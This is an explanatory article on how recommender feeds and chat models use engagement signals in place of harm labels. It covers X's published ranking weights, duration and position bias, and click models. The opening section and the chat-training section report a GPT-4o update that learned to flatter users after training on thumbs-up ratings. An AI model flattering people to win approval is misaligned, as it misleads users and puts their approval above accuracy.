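# Using engagement data in place of harm labels in recommender and chat systems

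## What engagement signals and harm labels are

An engagement signal is a recorded user action, such as a click, viewing time, a reply, a share, a report or a thumbs-up. A harm label is a human judgement, based on a written definition, that a post or chat reply is harmful. Social media platforms and chat services collect billions of engagement signals through ordinary use. Each harm label requires someone to read the item and compare it with the definition, so even a rich company has labels for only a tiny share of what it shows.

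Because data on harm is scarce or expensive to collect, companies use engagement as a proxy for it, both when they train a system and when they decide whether to launch a new version. The proxy is often reasonable. If thousands of people report a post as spam, it probably is spam. But the proxy can also fail badly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings and had begun to flatter them.

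### How a feed orders its items

A feed is a ranked list, and most large platforms build it in roughly the same way. The system first collects candidates for the list. X collects about 1,700 posts per request, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced the code the company released in 2025. Some of these posts come from accounts the user follows, and others from strangers whose posts match the user's interests.

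A model then predicts, for each candidate, how likely this particular user is to react in each of several ways. In the description published with its code, X (2026) lists fifteen such reactions, among them liking, replying, reposting, dwelling on the post, muting its author and reporting it. Meta uses more than 100 prediction models for Facebook's feed. Finally the system combines the predictions into one number:

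score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the weight the platform gives that reaction. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish estimating p, which is a forecast that can be right or wrong, from setting w, which is the platform's judgement of what a reaction is worth.

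Some numbers make this concrete. In the code X published in August 2026, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234, as JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reads it. Take two posts with invented probabilities:

| | Like | Reply | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 5 | −234 | |
| Post A | 10% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.103 |
| Post B | 6% | 4% | 0.04% | 0.136 |

Post B still ranks higher even though the user is twice as likely to report it, because the extra predicted replies outweigh the extra predicted reports. In a weighted sum, every reaction can be exchanged for every other at a fixed rate, a property Li and Gao call *engagement fungibility*. At these weights, one extra percentage point of reply probability offsets about 0.02 points of report probability.

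JOPR points out that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other people did. One report therefore does not cancel 468 likes, a claim that came from dividing the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability needs a very large weight to affect the score. The weights also change. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the code by a user called Mick, reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December 2026, in four steps.

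The predictions come from past reactions. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at LinkedIn. Each appearance of a post in a member's feed becomes a training example, and the model learns to predict what the member did, such as dwelling on the post, liking it, commenting, sharing it, or doing nothing. The engineers update the model every day, so yesterday's reactions influence today's order. They call these recorded actions "labels", which is the standard term in machine learning but can mislead newcomers, because these labels are engagement signals, recorded without anyone judging the post.

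Recommender systems usually handle judgements about harm separately from engagement signals. X removes posts flagged for spam, violence or gore in a filtering step after ranking. Meta moves a post down if it predicts that the post is problematic, and one input to that prediction is whether independent fact-checkers have rated the content false. Outsiders can see much less of how systems handle harm. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's running system depends on a model, service, list of labels or setting missing from the 2025 release, and the components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

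### How a chat model learns and changes

A chat service uses one model to write replies instead of ranking posts, and engagement affects that model through training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* describes the training sequence for ChatGPT. Engineers start with a base model that has learned to continue text. They fine-tune it on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to many prompts, each reply receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

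The scores come from several sources. A common one is a reward model, a second model trained on people's preferences or ratings to score replies. Combining several scores requires choosing weights, as it does in a feed. Suppose a blunt, accurate reply scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for predicted user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.8. With equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. If correctness counts three times as much as approval, the accurate reply scores higher, 0.775 to 0.725.

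A platform can change how much weight its feed gives a signal by editing a configuration file. In a chat model, training builds that choice into the parameters, so undoing it means training again or returning to an older version. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. For each one, it tested many small training adjustments separately, merged them into a single model and evaluated that model before launch.

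### Why harm labels are scarce

The most obvious reason to use engagement data instead of harm labels is that labels are expensive, especially when harm is rare. If one view in 1,000 is of a harmful post, a random sample of 10,000 views will contain about 10 harmful ones. If three people each spend a minute on every item, labeling the sample takes 500 hours, and the true rate could still be anywhere from about half to nearly double the estimate. A company that wants to know the rate for one language or one kind of harm needs a new sample.

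Because harmful items are rare, even a small error rate can also make most flagged items false alarms. If a careful rater catches nine of the ten harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of about 10,000 harmless ones, the rater will flag about 109 items, of which 100 are harmless. Other raters can review the flagged items, but even careful raters will disagree about some of them. Whether they judge a joke hateful or a diet tip dangerous depends on where the written definition draws the line and on what they know about the people involved.

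Sometimes the correct label is not yet known. To study misinformation on X, Li and Gao labelled posts by the credibility of the websites they link to. They decided against labelling individual claims, partly because there is no agreed definition of misinformation at that level and partly because new posts circulate before anyone has checked them. Their method is workable, but it mislabels true stories on disreputable sites and false stories on reputable ones.

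Other harm never appears in the item. A person who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may fall ill weeks later, but the service's records end with the conversation. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that some of the most serious effects, such as polarisation and a distorted sense of what other people believe, emerge only when millions of users interact with a ranking system. The argument rests on a synthesis of earlier research, and the causal evidence on some of these outcomes, particularly adolescent mental health, is still disputed. If the argument is right, a rater could look at every post in such a feed and find nothing to label as harmful.

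### Two readings of engagement

With so few labels available, companies read harm out of engagement in two different ways, which rest on different assumptions.

One way to use engagement data in place of harm labels is to treat *negative reactions as evidence of harm*. These reactions include reports, hides, mutes, blocks and thumbs-down ratings. X gives blocking, muting and reporting negative weights. Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system* explains that hiding a post on Threads, Meta's text-based network, also helps to limit similar content in that user's feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the high weight on predicted negative feedback in Twitter's 2023 code, because users could improve their own feeds by telling the system what they did not want.

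These systems mostly capture dislike. X says its negative weights push down content the user "would likely dislike", which is a fair description and a narrower one than harm. People hide holiday photographs of a former partner and report political opponents, while members of a private group that trades racist jokes have little reason to report the jokes. A report comes closest to a harm label, since Meta asks users to report what they think breaks its rules, but the person reporting has usually not read how the rules define a violation and often has a stake in the outcome.

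The other reading treats *positive reactions as evidence that nothing is wrong*. Clicks, long viewing and return visits count as signs that people got what they came for. This assumption is rarely stated, and it matters most when a company decides what to launch. When LinkedIn tested its new ranking model on live traffic, time spent rose by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares together rose by 3.52%. Hertel and colleagues name these as the key online metrics for the feed. They are sensible measures of whether members use the product more. Anyone who treats them as sufficient grounds for a launch also assumes that members who stay longer are not seeing worse content, which neither metric measures.

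Positive signals are also more plentiful than negative ones. Meta distinguishes explicit signals, such as a like or a comment, from implicit ones, such as viewing a post. Everyone who scrolls produces viewing time, whereas reporting a post takes effort and an opinion. A harmful post that holds people's attention can therefore collect many positive signals and very few negative ones.

Some companies try to measure what people think on reflection. Meta, for example, surveys users about whether a post was "worth your time" and trains models to predict the answers. Lerman recommends more of this kind of measurement, because researchers tend not to distinguish between behaviour (what people do), preference (what they want, on impulse or on reflection) and value (what they are committed to over time). A survey answer is better evidence of preference than a click, but it is not a harm label, because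 a user can consider a false rumour worth their time.

### The notation and the two gaps

Four symbols are enough to state the problem exactly. Take one user, one item and one kind of reaction, say a report.

- S = 1 if the user actually saw the item, and 0 otherwise.
- R = 1 if the user would react on seeing it, and 0 otherwise.
- C = S × R is the recorded reaction. It equals 1 only if the user both saw the item and reacted.
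- H = 1 if the item is harmful under the written definition, and 0 otherwise.

R has a value even for a post the user never saw, because it describes what the user would do. The service observes C for every item, S only imperfectly (a post can load on a screen without anyone looking at it) and H only for the few items that people have labelled. Each kind of reaction has its own R and C. Under the negative reading, C = 1 for a report is a sign that H = 1, and under the positive reading, C = 1 for a click or a long view is a sign that H = 0.

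The same symbols apply to a chat service, except that the user normally sees only the reply the model wrote. S = 1 for that reply and S = 0 for all the other replies it might have written, which users cannot rate.

**C differs from R because users don't see every item.** A zero in the log may mean that the user saw the item and didn't click, or never got that far down the page. Suppose 5% of users would click on each of two posts if they saw it. If 80% of them see the top post and 20% see the lower one, the log shows click rates of 4% and 1%. This fourfold difference is entirely due to position bias, which click models are designed to remove.

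Reports have the same problem. Suppose a harmful post loads on 1,000 screens, 300 people see it, and 2% of them report it, producing 6 reports. A harmless but divisive post loads on 5,000 screens, 3,000 people see it, and 1% of them report it, producing 30 reports. By raw count, the harmless post looks five times worse. Dividing reports by the number of people who saw each post correctly ranks the harmful post higher, at 2% against 1%.

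**R differs from H because people react to posts for many reasons.** If the only change to the example were that 3% of viewers reported the divisive post, that post would look worse than the harmful one, even after a perfect correction for who saw each post. Only human judgements of the posts themselves can reveal this mistake.

In deployed systems, a user's reaction to an item depends on more than the item itself. Hertel and colleagues found that a LinkedIn member who dwells for more than 15 seconds on the first post in a session is more likely to do so on later ones, so dwell time partly measures how much time the member has to spare. Meta notes that a like is a strong sign of value from some people, while others never use the button.

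Replies are the hardest signal to interpret. Li and Gao class them as effortful, reflective reactions, and their data from the 2024 US election give this some support. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on posts linking to low-credibility sources, compared with 46.4% on posts linking to high-credibility ones. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, because angry replies led to more of the same, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. Both can be true, because replies can be thoughtful or angry, and low-credibility sources and ragebait are different harms.

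X responded by raising the weight on predicted replies between people who follow each other, from 5 to 20 for original posts. Bier said that ragebait fell sharply, though Engadget's reporter had not noticed a drop. By Mick's reading, X has since begun to label posts that fish for replies and to leave their predicted replies out of the score. One switch is missing from the public code, however, so the rule may not be live. An automated check assigns the label, so someone still has to read a sample of the posts to see whether the labels are correct.

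## Choosing the harm to measure and the signals to log

Reviewers need a written definition of harm before they can check a sample of posts for it. The definition has to specify who is at risk (the viewer, the person in the post or the wider public), whether one item can cause the harm or only many together, and whose judgement counts. It also has to come before the choice of signals, because a signal that works under one definition can be useless under another.

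A short video might show a boy crying over his brother's death. Most raters would call this one video harmless to viewers, and the occasional viewer who finds it too upsetting can hide it. But if a classmate filmed the boy without asking, the boy is harmed, and ten thousand viewers may like the video without their reactions revealing that harm. A single report from him is better evidence than all of those likes, provided the service records that the person reporting is the person shown. If the caption falsely blames a vaccine for the death, viewers who believe it will share the video, so shares may rise with the harm, and only someone who checks the claim can supply the label.

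Harm from a long run of sad videos is harder to measure. Suppose two users each watch 200 videos in a week, and 10 of the first user's videos are about grief or loneliness, compared with 120 of the second's. Raters who judge the videos one at a time call every one harmless, so the measured prevalence of harm is zero in both feeds. Yet if the second user is already depressed, the run may be making the depression worse. To detect that, the platform has to define harm for a user's week instead of for each video, for example as a week in which more than half of the viewing is about grief and the user reports feeling worse. The useful signals are then the share of viewing that goes to one topic, session length and the user's own answer to a question about mood. Hides and reports won't help, because the user may watch every video to the end without objecting.

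A service also has to define the harm before it starts logging, because if it stores only totals for each post, it can't later work out what one person saw in a week. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 code can keep the necessary kind of record. It can log how many left-, right- and neutral-labelled posts each viewer received, together with the viewer's user ID, although the setting is off by default. They warn that inferring the politics of identifiable people comes close to processing a specially protected category of data under EU law. Counting the grief videos each user sees would raise a similar problem, because the count is close to a record of that person's mental health.

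Platforms increasingly use language models to judge content, which can leave the definitions of labels unwritten or unpublished. X's model Grok labels posts with terms such as "slop" and "low quality", and Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of either in the release. A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Meta's AI agent, Muse, which receives a message that a web address is on a "safety blocklist" when the system blocks it. That list includes the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

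### Clicks and viewing time

A click mostly reflects curiosity about a headline or thumbnail, because people click before seeing the content. Clicks are plentiful because nearly everyone clicks, but anyone can inflate the count with a misleading title. Many video and content platforms therefore count only clicks that lead to sustained viewing. X does something similar. By Mick's reading of the December 2026 code, opening a post has a weight of 0.274, and staying for ten seconds or more adds 0.385.

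*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864 about reactions between interest and rejection. Respondents described continuing with a video or product page after realising they did not want it, which the paper calls *tolerance*, and linked this to wasted time and frustration. In logs from shopping and short-video platforms, users who showed more of this behaviour were less active. In a live test on a video platform with millions of users, training the model to distinguish such views from plain interest raised the share of users who returned the next day by up to 0.67%. These findings are good evidence that clicks and views overstate interest, but weaker evidence about harm because, as the researchers point out, people also return out of habit or compulsion.

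Viewing time is the most plentiful signal and the most ambiguous. People may keep a post on screen because they enjoy it, are horrified by it, need time to read dense text or have put the phone down. Creators can increase viewing time by withholding the ending or showing text too briefly to read the first time. JOPR found that in X's August 2026 weights, merely pausing on a post adds nothing, while each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004. Thirty predicted seconds therefore add 0.12, as much as a 24% chance of a like.

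Viewing time also depends on how long the video is, an effect that researchers call *duration bias*. Suppose someone watches 18 seconds of a 20-second clip and 60 seconds of a ten-minute film. The film has the longer viewing time, but the person watched 90% of the clip and only 10% of the film. Percentages favour short videos in general because they are easy to finish.

The usual remedy is to compare each view only with views of videos of similar length. The platform sorts its videos into bands by length, ranks the viewing times within each band, and trains the model to predict each view's percentile instead of its duration. Suppose 60% of views of clips around 20 seconds long last less than 18 seconds, and 75% of views of films around ten minutes long last less than a minute. An 18-second view of a clip is then at the 60th percentile and a one-minute view of a film is at the 75th, so the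 view of the film is the stronger sign of interest. Zou and colleagues cite a quantile method of this kind by Zhan and colleagues.

Even after adjusting for video length, watch time can understate interest, because a person who finishes a 15-second clip might have kept watching if it were longer. Zhao and colleagues estimate this *counterfactual watch time*. Neither correction shows whether the viewing was good for the person. A grief video with watch time at the 95th percentile for its length held someone's attention unusually well, but it may have been consoling them or keeping them miserable.

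### Replies, shares and reaction icons

Replying takes more effort than tapping a reaction, so replies are rarer. Among the 2024 election posts that Li and Gao matched on total engagement, those linking to high-credibility sources averaged 8.0 likes, 3.2 reposts and 2.1 replies. A logged reply can be agreement, an argument, a correction or abuse, and telling which requires reading its text.

Li and Gao found that replies made up a larger share of engagement on longer posts and on posts by authors with large followings or paid verification. Angry or disgusted language had almost no relation to the mix of engagement types in their data. A high share of replies may therefore reflect the author's prominence as much as the quality of the post. Creators can also raise that share by ending a post with a provocative question, and automated accounts can supply the replies.

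People can repost with one tap, and often do so without reading the post. Some repost to endorse it, others to show which side they are on, to warn their friends or to ridicule the author. Sending a post privately or copying its link is more deliberate, and fewer people see it, so people have less reason to perform. They may still be sharing the post as a warning, though. X's 2025 code also counts screenshots as positive engagement, according to Bekavac and Mayer, although people take screenshots of threats to keep as evidence.

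A like takes the least effort of any reaction and is sometimes just an acknowledgement between friends. The other icons are less precise than they look. A sad face is the ordinary response to the video of the crying boy, while an angry face may express anger at the post or at whatever it condemns. Facebook once gave an angry reaction more weight than a like. All these reactions are easy to buy in bulk or to solicit with a line such as "like if you agree".

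### Hides, "not interested", blocks and reports

Hiding a post or marking it "not interested" is private and has no social consequences for the user, but it often means only that the post was dull or repetitive. The people who use these controls know where to find them and believe they work, and they may include the poster's rivals. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, note that users deliberately change their behaviour to teach a feed what to show them.

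Muting and blocking are aimed at an account. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes muting as an option for people who don't want to see someone's posts, which need not imply that the person did anything wrong. Blocking also cuts off contact, so people who are being harassed have a particular reason to use it, but so do people who have just ended a relationship. If an account messages many strangers who soon block it, those blocks are much better evidence of harassment than the same number from its acquaintances, but a service can tell them apart only if it logs the earlier contact. Organised groups can also block an opponent in bulk.

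Reports are the rarest of these signals. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, cites X's explanation that its predicted probability of a report is on average less than a thousandth that of a like. If 5% of viewers like a post, fewer than one in 20,000 report it. A post with 2,000 views will usually have no reports, even if it is harmful.

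A report can also mean several things. Instagram asks users to report posts that break its guidelines and posts they think are spam or false news. A platform that logs reports without the stated reasons merges several kinds of harm into one number. Platforms should log both the reason and where the person saw the post. Antipov describes how X uses a negative reaction in ranking only if the post appeared in that person's home feed, which weakens coordinated reporting by people who followed a link from a group chat.

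### Why platforms combine signals

Meta says it uses many signals because no single prediction perfectly measures what a person values. The best prediction varies with the post. Predicted viewing time may matter more for a video, while a predicted click may matter more for a link to an article. Meta says it combines models to make Facebook valuable over the long term as well as at the moment of viewing.

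Arcamona and colleagues, several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, add that people want different things from different parts of an app. In Stories, where users look for close friends, Instagram relies on a history of likes and messages. In Explore, where they look for something new, it gives more weight to a post's general popularity. They acknowledge that relying heavily on engagement can entrench popular creators, favour short-term interests over considered ones and encourage sensational posts. To address some of these problems, Instagram has a separate rule that makes certain sensational or misleading content ineligible for recommendation, however much engagement it attracts.

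They also say that Instagram does not aim to keep people on the platform for as long as possible. They are insiders describing their own product, and outsiders cannot verify a company's aims. But the case for combining signals doesn't depend on this claim. If a single signal determined the ranking, creators would optimize for it, and any mistake in interpreting it would directly affect the feed.

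Combining signals cancels mistakes only when the signals are wrong in different ways. An enraging post may draw more clicks, longer viewing, more replies and more reposts, so adding predictions of all four repeats the same mistake four times.

### X's weights, and one post scored by hand

X is unusual in having published the weights it gives to different reactions. In its 2023 code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. By one analyst's reading, a reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 150 times as much as a like. The same code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for those who did not. The 2025 release listed 30 weights, all with a default value of zero, and withheld the values in use, so Bekavac and Mayer could see which reactions X predicted but not which ones raised a post's score.

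In August 2026 X published working values, including a reply weight reduced to 5. The table applies some of these values, as Antipov and JOPR list them, to invented predictions for one post and one viewer.

| Predicted reaction | Weight | Prediction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 8% | +0.0400 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | +0.0100 |
| Reply | 5 | 1.5% | +0.0750 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.3% | +0.0600 |
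| Open the post | 0.4 | 10% | +0.0400 |
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 12 seconds | +0.0480 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.2% | −0.0864 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | 0.05% | −0.0156 |
| Report | −234 | 0.005% | −0.0117 |
| **Total** | | | **0.1593** |

If the viewer doesn't follow the author, X multiplies the total by 0.75, giving 0.119. X also reduces the score for repeated posts by one author, among other adjustments. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, X compresses the score into a narrow range just above zero, so the post ranks below every post with a positive total.

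Of the three negative reactions, the predicted report has by far the largest weight but the smallest effect. "Not interested" subtracts more than seven times as much. For an ordinary viewer, most of the subtraction therefore comes from predicted dislike, and very little from the signal closest to a harm label. The report term matters when the model predicts that a viewer is unusually likely to report the item. At ten times the probability, 0.05%, it subtracts 0.117 and the total falls to 0.054.

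Mick reports December weights of 0.708 for a like, −55.72 for "not interested" and 0.274 for opening a post. With these weights and everything else unchanged, the example scores 0.138 instead of 0.159.

Publishing the weights also shows creators which user actions to encourage. Four days after the August release, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) passed on advice that described the weights as points per action, with 20 for a copied link. That is a misreading, because the weights multiply predictions, but the advice still gives creators a reason to ask followers to copy links. X's code now refers to a check for "copy link bait".

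Changing a ranker's weights may reduce harm less than their prominence suggests. Li and Gao simulated X's 2023 ranker, calibrated the simulation on posts from the 2024 US election and tried 2,083 sets of weights. About three quarters (74.3%) of the sets widened the advantage of posts linking to low-credibility sources. The 2026 cut in the reply weight, together with an equal weight for quotes, made no statistically significant difference to that advantage and hardly changed the order of posts. The study used simulated users and measured only one kind of harm, but the result fits the worry about shared mistakes, since reweighting still relies on the same predictions.

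### Detecting harm from the pattern of reactions

A ranker uses engagement logs to predict what one viewer will do. Platforms can also use those logs to classify an account or a post by checking whether the reactions to it resemble reactions to known offenders. Facebook built such a system, TIES (Temporal Interaction Embeddings), which Noorshams, Verma and Hofleitner presented at the KDD data-mining conference in 2020.

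TIES takes a sequence of interactions that records who did what to whom and when. It represents the participants as *embeddings*, lists of numbers learned from the network so that accounts with similar connections have similar numbers. A neural network then processes the sequence along with more stable facts about the account or post and estimates the probability of abuse. Facebook applied the system to fake accounts, misinformation and the risk that advertisers would not pay their bills.

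The order and timing of actions carry information that totals lose. Two accounts may each have sent 200 friend requests, one over five years and the other in its first hour. A model that uses order and timing can also work in languages for which the company has few raters, and spammers can't evade it by rewriting a message unless strangers also respond differently. But the model learned from examples already labeled as abusive, so it still depends on harm labels, though it extends them to more cases. It is likely to miss any kind of abuse that the labels missed. It also can't classify a post until some people have seen it and reacted.

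X's 2026 code includes simpler methods of this kind. A "fast reply spam" label restricts replies that arrive seconds after a stranger's post. Timing alone also catches people having a quick conversation. In late 2026, X first exempted users' replies to posts that mention them by name, then their replies to someone who had replied to them.

Another rule, built but switched off in early December, would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if its reposts exceeded 7% of its likes, or if people clicked its links unusually often. X's name for what the rule is meant to catch is "negativity". Such a repost limit could catch posts from reliable and unreliable sources alike. In Li and Gao's matched election posts, reposts averaged about 46 per 100 likes for low-credibility sources and 40 for high-credibility ones, both far above the limit.

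Their own proposal reduces a post's score when the model predicts few replies and quotes, which allows a rough test of how well predicted reactions separate low-credibility posts from high-credibility ones. It cut the scores of 63.4% of low-credibility posts by more than half, but also those of 47.3% of high-credibility posts. They designed it to adjust a ranking, and it would be a poor detector. If 100 posts in 1,000 came from low-credibility sources, flagging every post whose score fell by more than half would catch about 63 of them along with 426 others. About 13% of the flagged posts would be low-credibility, compared with 10% of all posts.

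## Separating what people saw from what they chose: click models

A click model is a probability model that splits a recorded click (C) into two events, seeing an item (S) and choosing it (R). Researchers developed click models for search engines, which show short ranked lists, but the models apply equally to likes and reports in a feed.

### Eye-tracking and swapped results

The method grew out of two experiments with students at Cornell University. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, gave each student ten questions to answer with Google and tracked their eyes as they read the results. The 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. Attention dropped after the second result, and again around the sixth because only five or six fitted on the screen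 without scrolling. The students mostly read downwards. They had looked at the second result in 83% of cases before clicking the third, but they looked at the result just below the one they clicked only about half the time.

For the second experiment, the researchers altered Google's order without telling the students. Some students saw the top two results swapped and others saw the whole page reversed, and none of them suspected anything. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising their summaries looked. On unaltered pages, students who clicked only one of the top two results chose the first 19 times out of 20 when the judges preferred it, but chose the second only 2 times out of 7 when the judges preferred that one. On the swapped pages, they chose the second result 7 times out of 17 when the judges preferred it.

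Clicks depended on the quality of the results as well as their position. When the researchers reversed the order of the results, the average rank of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. Students went further down the page to find something good, but they also settled for worse results than before. The usable recordings in the second experiment came from only 16 students, all looking at desktop pages of about ten links, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for a phone feed. The experiment is more useful for showing that people have probably rejected a second result they didn't click, but may never have seen an unclicked ninth result.

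### The position-based model

The simplest click model turns this distinction into a product:

P(C = 1) = P(S = 1 at position k) × P(R = 1 for the item)

In the *position-based model*, people click only on items they have seen, the chance of seeing an item depends only on its position, and people who see it decide whether to click based only on the item itself. Under these assumptions, dividing an item's click rate by the chance that it was seen gives the click rate among people who saw it.

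Suppose everyone sees position 1 and a quarter of people see position 3. Item A appears at position 1 and item B at position 3, each 1,000 times.

| | Clicks | Raw click rate | Chance of being seen | Corrected click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A, position 1 | 100 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Item B, position 3 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A got twice as many clicks as B. But only about 250 people saw B, and 50 of them clicked it, so dividing each item's clicks by the number of people who saw it puts B ahead. Inverse-propensity weighting is based on applying this division to every reaction in a training set.

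The reversal depends on the figure of 0.25. If half the users saw position 3, the two items would tie, and if 60% saw it, A would stay ahead. Errors in the estimated chance of being seen matter more further down the page, where the correction divides by smaller numbers. An overestimate of 0.05 changes little at position 1, but it halves the corrected rate at a position that only 5% of people see.

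### Reading down the list

Giving each position a fixed chance of being seen ignores what the other items are. *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* (Chapelle and Zhang, 2009) gives an example from British search logs. When the main MySpace site came first for the query "myspace", 97% of people clicked it. When it came second, below the site's UK version, only 11% did, because most people already had what they wanted. A model that adjusted only for position, trained without the first-place showings, predicted a click rate of 21% at the top, because moving from second place to first roughly doubles the click rate on average.

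The *cascade model* deals with this by making visibility depend on the items above. People read from the top, click the first item that appeals to them, and stop. If rₖ is the chance that someone who sees the item at position k finds it appealing, then

P(C = 1 at position k) = rₖ × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₖ₋₁)

The terms after rₖ give the probability that the reader skipped every item above position k and so reached it. If the second item has r = 0.3, 27% of readers click it when the top item appeals to 10% of them, but only 3% click it when the top item appeals to 90%.

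*An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell, Taylor and colleagues, 2008) tested click models by altering the order of results on a major search engine. Models in which attention simply decays with rank fitted the clicks badly, and the cascade model best explained clicks at the early ranks. However, it allows only one click per search, which is a serious restriction in a feed, where people may like three posts in a row.

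Chapelle and Zhang's *dynamic Bayesian network* keeps the downward reading but lets people click and carry on. It gives each item two numbers. Attraction, a, is the chance that someone who sees the link clicks it, and satisfaction, s, is the chance that someone who clicks finds what they wanted. A satisfied reader stops. An unsatisfied reader moves on to the next item with probability γ, called perseverance, and otherwise gives up. The chance that someone who saw one item also sees the next is therefore

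γ × (1 − a × s)

The model predicted click rates at the top position most accurately when γ was 0.9. For the MySpace site, it predicted 95%, and the actual rate was 97%.

Separating attraction (a) from satisfaction (s) helps with misleading headlines. Suppose a lurid headline has a = 0.4 and s = 0.1, while a plain one has a = 0.2 and s = 0.6. People who see the lurid headline are twice as likely to click, but their chance of ending up satisfied, a × s, is 0.04, compared with 0.12 for the plain one.

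Nobody records satisfaction directly, so the model infers it from where people stop clicking. The inference is easiest if γ = 1, because people then keep reading until they are satisfied, so their last click must have satisfied them and they must have seen everything above it. Suppose an item was at or above the last click in 100 searches. If people clicked it in 40 of those searches, and it was the last click in 10, then a = 40/100 = 0.4 and s = 10/40 = 0.25.

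But people also stop looking when they give up. Chapelle and Zhang found that the first version of their model counted people as satisfied with a page even when they had then pressed "next" for more results, so they extended the model to include those clicks. Even a correct estimate of satisfaction only shows that the person stopped looking. A page giving a dangerous dose of a medicine may satisfy everyone who opens it. The assumption that satisfied people stop also transfers poorly to feeds, where someone who enjoys a post usually keeps scrolling.

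### Trust bias

In all these models, an item's position affects whether people see it but not what they think of it once they do. Yet the Cornell students looked at the top two results about equally and still clicked the upper one more often. This is called *trust bias*. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) explains that people click high-ranked items partly because they trust the system that ranked them.

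Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, added it to the position-based model:

P(C = 1) = vₖ × [hₖ × q + mₖ × (1 − q)]

Here vₖ is the chance that a user sees the item at position k, and q is the chance that the item is relevant, meaning what the user was looking for. A user who sees the item at position k clicks it with probability hₖ if it is relevant, or by mistake with probability mₖ if it is not.

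The researchers fitted this model to search logs from Gmail and Google Drive. The value of h hardly changed with position, so people who saw a relevant result usually clicked it wherever it was. The value of m was much higher near the top, so most of the error came from clicks on irrelevant results ranked there. Trust bias was stronger in Drive than in Gmail, which suggests that a platform can't reuse values estimated on another product.

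Adding trust bias to the earlier example widens the gap between the items. Suppose h is 0.95 at both positions, while m is 0.06 at position 1 and 0.02 at position 3. Solving the equation for q gives about 0.045 for item A and 0.19 for item B, so B is more than four times as likely to be relevant, instead of twice. Dividing the click rate by the chance of being seen doesn't correct for mistaken clicks, which add to the rate and have to be subtracted.

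A live test on Gmail search, with about 100 million queries for each version, modestly supported the trust model. A ranker trained with the trust model's corrections had a click-through rate 0.33% higher than one trained with corrections from random swaps under the plain position-based model. The difference was statistically significant, but more clicks are only indirect evidence that the ranker had learned what was relevant.

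### Estimating the chance of being seen

The most direct way to estimate visibility is to move items at random. For a small share of requests, the platform decides by chance whether to swap the items at positions 1 and 3. The top items that stay and the top items that move are then equally good on average, so under the position-based model any fall in clicks must come from lower visibility. If the top items get 120 clicks per 1,000 showings when they stay and 30 when they move, people see position 3 a quarter as often as position 1.

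Swaps measure only the ratio between how often people see two positions, but that is enough for ranking, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the order. However, swaps give some users worse results, and moving a post from position 20 to the top could expose many people to a harmful post that the ranker had rightly put low down. Swapping neighbouring items and multiplying the ratios is less disruptive. If people see position 2 half as often as position 1, and position 3 half as often as position 2, the ratio between positions 3 and 1 is again 0.25.

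Platforms can often avoid deliberate swaps because they already run several versions of their ranker. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2018) uses items that one version placed at position k and another placed elsewhere for the same query. If the platform assigns queries to versions at random, as in an A/B test, these differences work like swaps. The method also corrects for versions that place an item at one position more often than at another. The assignment has to be independent of the query, because if one version served mostly teenagers and another mostly adults, a difference in clicks could come from the audience.

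The researchers tried this on a search engine for research papers, with three rankers and about 53,000 queries, half of them set aside for a conventional swap experiment. The two methods gave similar estimates, but those from natural variation were more precise. In Google Drive, two rankers agreed on the top five results for 75% of queries. This left much less variation to use, but the estimates were still close to those from swaps.

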